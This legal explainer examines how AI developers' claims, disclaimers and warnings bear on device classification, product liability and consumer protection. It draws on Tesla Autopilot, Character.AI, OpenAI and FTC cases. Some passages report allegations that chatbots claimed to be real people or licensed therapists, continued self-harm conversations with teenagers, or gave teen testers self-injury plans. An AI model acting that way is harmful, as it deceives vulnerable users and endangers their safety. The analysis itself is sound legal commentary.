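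US law gives a chatbot's developer less protection. The FDA can consider a product's design and what the company knows as well as what it says, and an answer that names a user's probable illness is at least as close to diagnosis as a blood-pressure reading. The wellness guidance would not cover such an answer. Boubker, writing for the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on the same day. The statutory exclusion behind that guidance concerns software that advises health professionals, so it offers little protection for a chatbot aimed at patients.

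Suppose the fictional company Tessel adds a health mode to its consumer assistant, with a notice that reads "This is not medical advice." The cases and the FDA's reasoning suggest that some of its features could count as a medical device while others would not.

| Feature | EU device law | US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Files and reformats letters from a doctor | Not a device: administrative | Probably not a device |
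| Suggests a regular bedtime from a sleep diary | Not a device: wellbeing | General wellness |
| Warns that two of the user's medicines interact | Very probably a device, by the reasoning in Snitem | Probably a device |
| Names the likeliest cause of the user's symptoms | Probably a device | Probably a device |

The notice does not change the last two rows, because the software still produces the same conclusions about the same person. Tessel can remove those features or accept that they are medical and describe them properly. The UK regulator, the MHRA, also starts from the manufacturer's intention in its older *Guidance on legislation*. That intention defines whether a product has a medical purpose, so a vague description leaves the central question open.

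A usable description of Tessel's medicines feature might read: "For adults who take prescription medicines at home. Compares the medicines the user enters with a database of known interactions and lists any matches. Not for children, for choosing a dose or for emergencies. Ask a pharmacist before changing any medicine." Unlike "Supports you on your health journey", it identifies the user, the input, the output and the limits, so an engineer could design a test from it. Unlike the disclaimer "not medical advice", its exclusions narrow a medical purpose that Tessel admits, and the software can enforce some of them, for instance by refusing to suggest a dose.

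### Disclaimers that contradict the product

US courts have the most experience with disclaimers that deny a purpose altogether. In a 1985 case, the court held that cocaine substitutes labelled as incense and "not for drug use" were drugs because the overall circumstances showed what the vendor intended. In 2016 an appeals court upheld the FDA's authority over synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption". The FDA also lists prosecutions of people who sold the active ingredients of drugs such as Viagra with labels like "herbal" or "for research only".

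BioSemi also stated in its material that its product was not for diagnosis or treatment, and BioSemi won. The difference is that scientists really did use ActiveTwo for research, so the disclaimer described an actual market. A lawyer can test a software disclaimer in the same way by asking who would still want the product if every customer obeyed it. Plenty of people would want a sleep tracker that they may not use for diagnosis, but hardly anyone would want a symptom checker with that restriction.

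The US precedents are an imperfect guide to health software. Most concern drugs, and many of the sellers were plainly evading the law, unlike a company with a plausible wellness product. WHOOP's case is closer to ordinary software, but the FDA settled it by letter, so it set no judicial precedent on whether a prominent, sincere disclaimer can prevail over a design that suggests diagnosis. In Europe, the blank wristbands had no medical function that a disclaimer could contradict.

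Removing contradictory statements late can itself create evidence of intended use. In one import case, the FDA relied partly on the importer's edits to its website and blog, which deleted references to the amount of a psychoactive ingredient to conceal what the product was for. A software company that corrects its health claims should therefore also change the feature, and record when and why it changed both.

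## Product liability: statements as evidence of what users could expect

Suppose the medicines feature from the last section misses a dangerous interaction and a user ends up in hospital. A court hearing the user's claim for compensation has to decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and the developer's public statements are part of the evidence. The court does not have to decide whether the feature is a high-risk system or a medical device.

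A developer's clear and consistent exclusion of a use can settle classification under Annex III, but in a liability case predictable misuse counts directly. A statement can also matter without naming a use, as when the claim "Tested by doctors" affects how far buyers trust a product.

### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

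The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Some summaries still use the wording from before a May 2026 correction, "after 9 December". The 1985 rules still govern older products, but a later change may bring an existing AI service under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification". Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. Adding blood-test interpretation to an office assistant could meet both conditions.

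Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Claimants sue under the national act, so a lawyer should check the act and its start date on EUR-Lex, which lists the measures each state has reported. If a state is late, a claimant cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The national acts should differ little in substance, because Article 3 bars states from adopting stricter or looser rules unless the directive allows them.

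A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if another company built the model inside. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand are therefore liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money their customers lose. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data outside professional use. An applicant wrongly rejected by a ranking tool would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination or data protection law.

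The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind one system. Lawmakers were still divided in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

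#### How a court decides that a product is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, and the developer's statements are relevant to several of those the article lists.

| Circumstance in Article 7(2) | How the developer's statements matter |
|---|---|
| Presentation, labelling and instructions | They raise or lower the safety people can expect |
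| Reasonably foreseeable use | A list of prohibited uses shows which uses the developer foresaw |
| Needs of the intended users | Marketing to children or patients brings their needs into the test |
| A purpose of preventing damage | If the developer sells the product as a safeguard, its failure to protect counts against it |
| Product safety requirements | The stated purpose can decide which requirements apply |
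| When the product left the manufacturer's control | If the developer still controls updates, its later statements may count too |

The examples of presentation in Article 7 do not include advertising, whereas the AI Act's definition of intended purpose does. Advertising still seems to count as presentation, because the examples are not exhaustive and the court must consider everything relevant. Recital 30 refers to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so the injured person probably need not have seen the advertisement. It also matters more whether many people could have formed an expectation from a statement than whether it appeared in the manual or on a billboard.

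According to recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Under the same recital, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which limits the value of small print.

#### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. For an AI product, the claimant might ask for the tests behind an advertised accuracy figure, complaints about the same fault, and marketing drafts that the company's engineers rejected.

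Article 10 then eases the burden of proof. The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. An earlier classification mistake can trigger this third presumption. For example, Annex III of the AI Act includes systems for prioritising emergency patients. If a provider wrongly treats such a system as low-risk and skips the required risk management after December 2027, an injured patient could probably use that breach to obtain the presumption.

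The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A model card can help the claimant show this likelihood. If the developer states in the card that the model often invents drug names, the claimant does not need access to the model to show that a wrong answer probably came from a known weakness. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

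Article 15 of the directive prohibits a company from using its contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. The injured person's own fault can reduce or remove the compensation, but someone else's contribution to the accident cannot.

### Where a statement enters a US claim

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, so the rules vary by state. A single sentence on a website can support several legal claims, each with different requirements.

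Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that almost every state has adopted, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty". A claim that a product detects 95 percent of known drug interactions could be an express warranty. If the claim is untrue, the buyer does not have to prove negligence. A general disclaimer does not cancel a specific promise when the two cannot reasonably be read as consistent. The main difficulty for AI companies' customers is that the Code covers goods, and courts disagree about whether software that people only use online qualifies.

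Misrepresentation requires a false statement that somebody relied on. For negligent misrepresentation, Florida requires the claimant to have relied on the statement, which excludes bystanders. Courts can reach a different result if the claim concerns a driver who may have believed the company. Singleton Schreiber's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, a law firm's account, describes a March 2025 California ruling in the case of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old killed when a Tesla using its driver-assistance software struck his family's pickup truck. The judge held that a jury could decide whether the driver had relied on overstated claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

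To prove that a user relied on a statement, a lawyer has to show how it reached them. A California court observed that Tesla buys no traditional advertising and reaches customers directly through its website, social media, press events and Musk's account, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Exposure may be easier to prove when a company uses few channels than when its claims are scattered across hundreds of advertisements.

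A manufacturer must warn of dangers that are neither obvious nor already known to the user. Advertising can make a danger less obvious, as when a company says its product can handle a situation in which it fails.

Many states use a consumer-expectations test for claims that a design is defective. In Florida, a design fails this test if ordinary consumers would have expected the product to be safer when used as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. Florida courts also use a test that weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Marketing is directly relevant to the consumer-expectations test but has only a limited role in the risk-benefit test.

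Puffery is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on, and it normally does not count as a warranty or a misrepresentation. "The smartest assistant on earth" is puffery, whereas "checks every medicine you take" is a factual claim. Vague words may still influence what ordinary users expect, so a jury may be allowed to consider a slogan on a design claim even if a puffery defence has defeated the warranty claim.

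| Claim | What the statement does | Must someone have relied on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | Promises a fact as part of the sale | It must be part of the bargain; states differ on how to prove this |
| Misrepresentation | Misleads someone into acting | Yes, and in Florida the claimant personally if the claim is for negligence |
| Failure to warn | Makes the danger less obvious or undercuts a warning | Not to show that the danger was not obvious |
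| Defective design | Shapes what an ordinary consumer expects | No |

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S after dark in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's name for features that keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic ahead. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour and overrode the cruise control's limit of 45. While he was reaching for his dropped phone, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alert for them.

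The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records Tesla's public statements. According to a Tesla commercial, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming. In a 2017 talk, Musk predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. He also called cars with Autopilot "safer than human drivers", and Tesla's website presented crash figures to support the comparison.

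The owner's manual was much more cautious. It told drivers to use the steering feature, Autosteer, only on highways and limited-access roads, with their hands on the wheel and their full attention on the road. It also warned that relying on the cruise control to avoid a collision could cause death. Yet the car let McGee activate Autopilot on the two-lane county road where he crashed.

#### Why it did not matter that the driver missed the advertising

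There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think Musk had affected his decision to buy the car. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because every driver knows that looking away from the road is dangerous. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom rejected that framing and asked instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision.

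She found that reasonable people could disagree. The name "Autopilot" arguably suggested more than the car could do, and Tesla's surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself. Because the test concerns a reasonable person, she considered it irrelevant whether McGee himself had heard or relied on Tesla's statements. His beliefs mattered separately, because a manufacturer need not warn about a danger the user already knows. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving, but testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

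Tesla's warnings did not end the case either. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom regarded them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned both, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate, but the plaintiffs' expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to reach, and Bloom left the question to the jury.

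The claim for negligent misrepresentation failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said, but Tesla's statements remained evidence on the claims for failure to warn and defective design.

#### How the plaintiffs used the statements at trial

Before the trial, Bloom excluded Musk's remarks that were clearly about the future or only about fully self-driving cars. She admitted remarks about Autopilot in general because they could help jurors decide what an ordinary consumer would have expected. In a post-verdict motion, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had repeatedly violated this ruling and opened their closing argument with Musk's words. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the court also criticised the plaintiffs as "misleading" and "manipulative" for quoting statements out of context. A lawyer who quotes half a sentence about a future product may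 lose the court's trust, so the case file should contain the whole speech and its date.

The plaintiffs also sought punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In her pre-trial order, Bloom counted Tesla's public statements among the evidence that allowed this claim to go to the jury. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, believes this is how marketing evidence reached the jurors. According to Tesla, however, she ruled at the end of the evidence that the remarks could not prove the company deserved punishment, because McGee had not heard them and they had not caused the crash.

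The jury ruled against Tesla in August 2025, but the verdict does not show which evidence persuaded the jurors. They also heard that Tesla had not limited Autopilot to suitable roads, that it monitored drivers poorly, and that other crashes had happened. Tesla also objected that the plaintiffs had presented no evidence that Musk's remarks led ordinary consumers to expect the missing features. The case is good authority for admitting a developer's statements as evidence of expectations, but it does not establish that statements alone can make a product defective.

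#### How the jury divided the fault

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

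The result would probably differ under the new EU directive. Because the driver was a third party in relation to the people he hit, his fault would not reduce Tesla's liability to them. Tesla would have to pay their full losses and then try to recover part of the money from him. But the directive provides only for compensation, and punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the American award.

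#### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that she was not persuaded by Tesla's argument that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association that filed a brief for Tesla in July, listed the appeal as pending in August.

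The Chamber told the appeals court that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve a $200 million punishment when the driver was mainly to blame. According to Electrek, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million on the jury's figures. Reducing the amount alone would not affect Bloom's reasoning about Tesla's statements, but a new trial over the Musk evidence would weaken it considerably.

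### Chatbots: Garcia and Raine

In a claim about a chatbot, unlike one about a car, a court may first have to decide whether the chatbot is a product at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had used it heavily before he died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in another federal court in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations.

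Garcia's complaint contrasted the company's marketing, which promoted "AIs that feel alive", with a notice on the chat screen telling users that everything the characters said was made up. According to the complaint, some characters nevertheless claimed to be real people or licensed therapists. Such output is weak evidence of what a company intended, but in a liability case it is evidence of how the product behaved, and a chatbot that insists it is human can undermine the notice. The company's terms also allowed users as young as 13, which makes it hard to call a teenager's reaction unforeseeable.

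The parties in Garcia told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case produced a ruling on which claims could proceed but no finding that the app was defective. The ruling can also help defendants. In the Benavides order, Judge Bloom cited it for the rule that a claimant's knowledge of a product's risks can break the causal link.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides rely on the company's documents. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. In their amended complaint, they compare successive versions of OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior and argue that the company once told the model to refuse conversations about self-harm and later told it to continue them. If they are right, the guidelines show that OpenAI made this design choice deliberately, and when.

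In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited use for self-harm and barred users from getting around safety measures. OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to misuse of this kind and added that ChatGPT had urged the teenager more than a hundred times to seek help. No court had ruled on this defence when OpenAI filed its answer. Any later decisions should appear on the San Francisco Superior Court's docket.

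OpenAI's terms are weaker evidence in its favor than the chatbot's record of urging the teenager to seek help. An exclusion clause protects people who can read it and change what they do, and a teenager in crisis is among the least able to do that. By prohibiting use for self-harm, the company also showed that it had considered the danger. The chatbot's repeated recommendations to seek help are at least evidence of how the product behaved, although a jury would want to compare them with its other replies in the same conversations.

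### When a warning helps, and when it proves foresight

A warning is most useful to a defendant if it names a danger that users might not see, describes the possible injury and appears where they will read it in time. It can also help against punitive damages even when it does not prevent liability. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Banner*, a case over another fatal Tesla crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Judge Bloom did not follow that decision because she had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The disagreement between the two courts is central to Tesla's appeal.

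The same warning can help the claimant by showing that the developer expected the use. Florida requires manufacturers to warn about some dangers even when people use a product for an unintended purpose, and foreseeable use is part of the test for defective design. Tesla's manual ruled out using Autopilot on city streets, so Tesla could hardly claim that it had not considered that drivers might use it there.

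Proof that a developer foresaw misuse is most damaging when the developer could have enforced the limit on use. US crash investigators had recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and the plaintiffs' expert testified that Tesla had the technology to do so. Tesla also had records of McGee's behaviour. The car had temporarily locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattention, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Judge Bloom held that a jury could find reckless disregard for human life on this kind of evidence.

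AI developers are often in a similar position, because they can program a system to refuse a prohibited use and can see some of what customers do. For each exclusion clause, a lawyer should find out what the software does when a user ignores the clause. A clause that matches a built-in refusal supports the developer's account of the product. If the software carries out the prohibited task, the clause is mainly evidence that the developer knew the use was a problem.

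Tessel could face this problem with its medicines feature. Suppose it promises on its home page that the app "checks everything you take", but explains on a help page that the database does not cover herbal products. A customer enters warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can weaken it. The app reports no matches, and the customer has a stroke.

In the EU, the customer could argue that the promise entitled the public to expect a check of everything they entered, and that the feature failed to provide the protection Tessel sold it for. The help page would support an argument that the customer was partly at fault, but it would also prove that Tessel knew about the gap. A term excluding all liability would not protect Tessel from this claim. In Florida, the promise is specific enough to support a warranty claim if the court treats the app as goods.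 The customer could also argue that the reassuring result hid the danger. Tessel would have a much better defence if the app had marked St John's wort as "not checked" beside the result.

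## Consumer protection: when the statement itself breaks the law

Tessel's promise that its app "checks everything you take" could break consumer protection law even if no customer ever had a stroke, because the false or unsupported statement is itself the offence. An authority compares the message consumers took from the statement with the truth, and with the evidence the company held when it made the claim. It does not have to show that anyone was injured, that the product was defective or that it belongs to a particular risk class.

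### How the FTC tests a claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

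The FTC first works out the net impression of the whole advertisement, including the pictures, product name and layout. Sentences that are each literally true can mislead together, and small print rarely corrects a misleading headline. If the company addresses a particular group, such as patients or teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The FTC also excludes puffery at this stage.

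A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if it concerns health, safety or a product's central features.

An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a claim before publishing it, a requirement called substantiation. A company that publishes a guessed accuracy figure breaks this rule even if it confirms the figure a year later. How much evidence it needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that says "tests show" must have those tests.

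### Four AI cases

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC treated the slogan as part of a claim that the service could adequately replace a human lawyer, although the company could have defended it as a joke. That claim matters to someone deciding whether to hire a lawyer. DoNotPay had not tested whether its documents and advice matched a lawyer's work and had retained no attorneys to check them. The claim was therefore unsubstantiated, and the FTC did not need to decide how good the advice was.

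In letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC listed two other claims that it considered false or misleading. DoNotPay had promised to check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address, and had advertised features that its general subscription did not include.

According to an analysis in the Federal Register (2025), Workado said its detector could tell human from AI-generated text with over 98 percent accuracy, across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. Independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general content, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic text, although the company advertised the tool to ordinary users and said the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The high figure might have been defensible for student essays, but a test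 supports a claim only if the test material resembles what buyers will use the product on.

In the accessiBe case, the FTC read several kinds of material together. The company sold a plug-in that it said would make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. One advertisement, which the law firm Fredrikson quotes from the complaint, promised every business compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. The FTC found that the plug-in sometimes failed on basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images. Because accessiBe had said "any website", a few documented failures were enough to contradict the claim.

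The FTC also objected to articles on other websites that accessiBe had formatted to look like impartial reviews. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025), the company paid $1,900 for one of them and approved the text before publication. Such an article is deceptive about its author even if everything it says about the product is accurate.

Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. The FTC challenged its claims that the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that Evolv had also promised better accuracy and lower costs than metal detectors. In one school, the scanner missed a knife that someone later used to stab a student, according to GRC Report's *FTC Cracks Down on Evolv Technologies Over Misleading AI Security Claims*.

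Evolv's attempt to improve knife detection undermined its other claims. According to BABL AI's *FTC Settles with Evolv Technologies Over False AI Security Claims*, new settings in 2023 were meant to detect more knives but also caused more false alarms, so schools needed extra staff. A scanner can usually catch more weapons by flagging more harmless items such as laptops, so a claim about detection means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. The FTC alleged that the claims were central to schools' decisions to buy, which is strong evidence that they were material.

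The FTC settled all four cases, and the remedies differed.

| Company | Evidence its claim required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A comparison with human lawyers on the same tasks | Pay $193,000, notify subscribers, and make no claim to match a human professional without evidence |
| Workado | Tests on the kinds of text that customers check | Make no accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence |
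| accessiBe | Tests on a wide range of real websites | Pay $1 million, and make no claim to ensure compliance without evidence |
| Evolv | Detection and false-alarm rates at the settings schools use | Make no unsupported claims, and let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023 |

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final Workado order to 28 August 2025. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the standard for "competent and reliable" evidence about AI is still developing, but expects it to require information about a model's training and testing. A developer should therefore keep the test set, model version and date with each published figure.

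Settlements have limited weight as precedent. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, and no judge tested the evidence. A first deceptive claim normally carries no civil penalty, but breaking a final FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. In the Evolv case, FTC Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the part of the order that let schools cancel their contracts.

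### A claimed error rate

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent. It had also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. A hospital could not tell from these figures how a critical error differed from a severe one, or whether the company had counted errors per summary, per sentence or per fact.

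The unit also determines how much evidence the claim needs. If the rate is per summary, a company has to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a sample, but checking each sampled summary against the patient's record takes a clinician's time.

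Texas called the rate "likely inaccurate" but did not publish its own, so the case is weaker evidence of a false claim than Workado's. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the agreement requires Pieces to either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company paid nothing and, according to Healthcare Dive, believes its figure is accurate. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement deals only with the hallucination rate, ends after five years and could be lifted after one year.

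### Why the FTC reversed the Rytr order

In September 2024 the FTC also acted against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the complaint concerned a "Testimonial & Review" feature that let customers draft product reviews. The FTC alleged that the reviews were false and would deceive readers. Its case was based on what customers might do with the output, and it did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what the software could do.

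On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the conduct alleged in the complaint did not breach section 5 and that the order burdened AI developers too heavily, contrary to a presidential executive order and the government's AI Action Plan. Its consumer protection director objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The agency can reopen a final order if facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it, according to the FTC's *Rytr Order*. The privacy blog Inside Privacy calls the decision the first of its kind under the Action Plan.

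The FTC's decision to set aside its Rytr order makes it harder to hold a toolmaker responsible for its customers' deception. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

It does little to help a company that exaggerates. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that the FTC still intends to pursue firms that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and the agency finalised its orders against DoNotPay, accessiBe and Workado earlier in 2025. Holyoak, who supported the Evolv complaint, had dissented from the original Rytr order. A developer can treat accurate advertising as a stable legal duty, but its responsibility under this statute for customers' misuse depends more on who runs the agency.

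### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies partly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, whose test for deception closely resembles the FTC's. The statements Florida collected vary widely in strength.

| OpenAI's statement | Florida's evidence against it | Strength as a factual claim |
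|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model for one week, and gave a safety team 1 to 2 percent of its computing power after pledging 20 percent | Weak by itself, because it expresses an aim |
| Posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use and self-injury; the free version did not check users' ages | Strong |
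| Advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a farm, repair cars and manage health | Invented court cases, wrong tax advice and a study of poor medical answers | Fairly strong if viewers conclude that the answers are reliable |
| "Team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | The same errors | Open to argument, because it compares the product with professionals but is partly a figure of speech |

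Some of this evidence does not match the statement well. Florida cites a finding that AI assistants misreported the news about 45 percent of the time, but the study covered several companies' products. The researchers who posed as teenagers published their results in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so OpenAI can say they tested an older product. Florida will need to match each test to the product version available when the statement appeared.

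Florida also alleges deception by omission, because the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can point to the chat window's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Under a net-impression test, a court would ask whether people who saw only the advertisement would have known this.

To prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The company's knowledge affects the penalty, which can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. OpenAI could reply that it disclosed the risk, but few parents who saw a post about teenagers' safety would have read the report.

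The complaint also shows why it is useful to keep copies of public statements. Florida notes that OpenAI once described ChatGPT's memory feature as making it "more helpful as you chat" and has since changed the wording. But for several advertisements, the complaint's footnotes cite only OpenAI's general LinkedIn page, where newer posts soon push older ones down the page, so the images reproduced in the complaint may be the easiest record to check.

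In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), the eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. Texas sued later that month (Newsroom America, 2026, *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation*).

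The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while failing to disclose risks it knew about, including dangerous medical advice, reinforcement of delusions and encouragement of self-harm. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want to restrict self-improving AI models until their developer can show that the models are aligned with human values. A ruling that a safety claim was deceptive would not by itself justify that restriction, which goes well beyond advertising.

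Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also used Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Bird replied that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Because Altman was not claiming that the product is safe, the remark is poor evidence of deception, but it is better evidence that OpenAI's leadership expected some harm while the company was reassuring parents.

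OpenAI answers mainly by describing its safeguards. It told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. In a longer statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI calls the protections "industry-leading" and concedes that "no system can be perfect".

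These answers may matter a great deal to a judge considering an injunction, because they describe the current product. They are weaker evidence of whether earlier statements were true. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, two months after Florida sued, so that product cannot support a claim made in the spring. An average of 15 minutes is also weak evidence about the few heavy users on whom the states' examples focus.

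### Chatbots presented as licensed professionals

Some states have narrower rules about professional status, under which an authority doesn't have to argue about net impression. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits the developer or deployer of an AI system from using terms or phrases that imply a licensed human health professional is providing its care or advice. The rule covers advertising and the system's "functionality". Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce the law.

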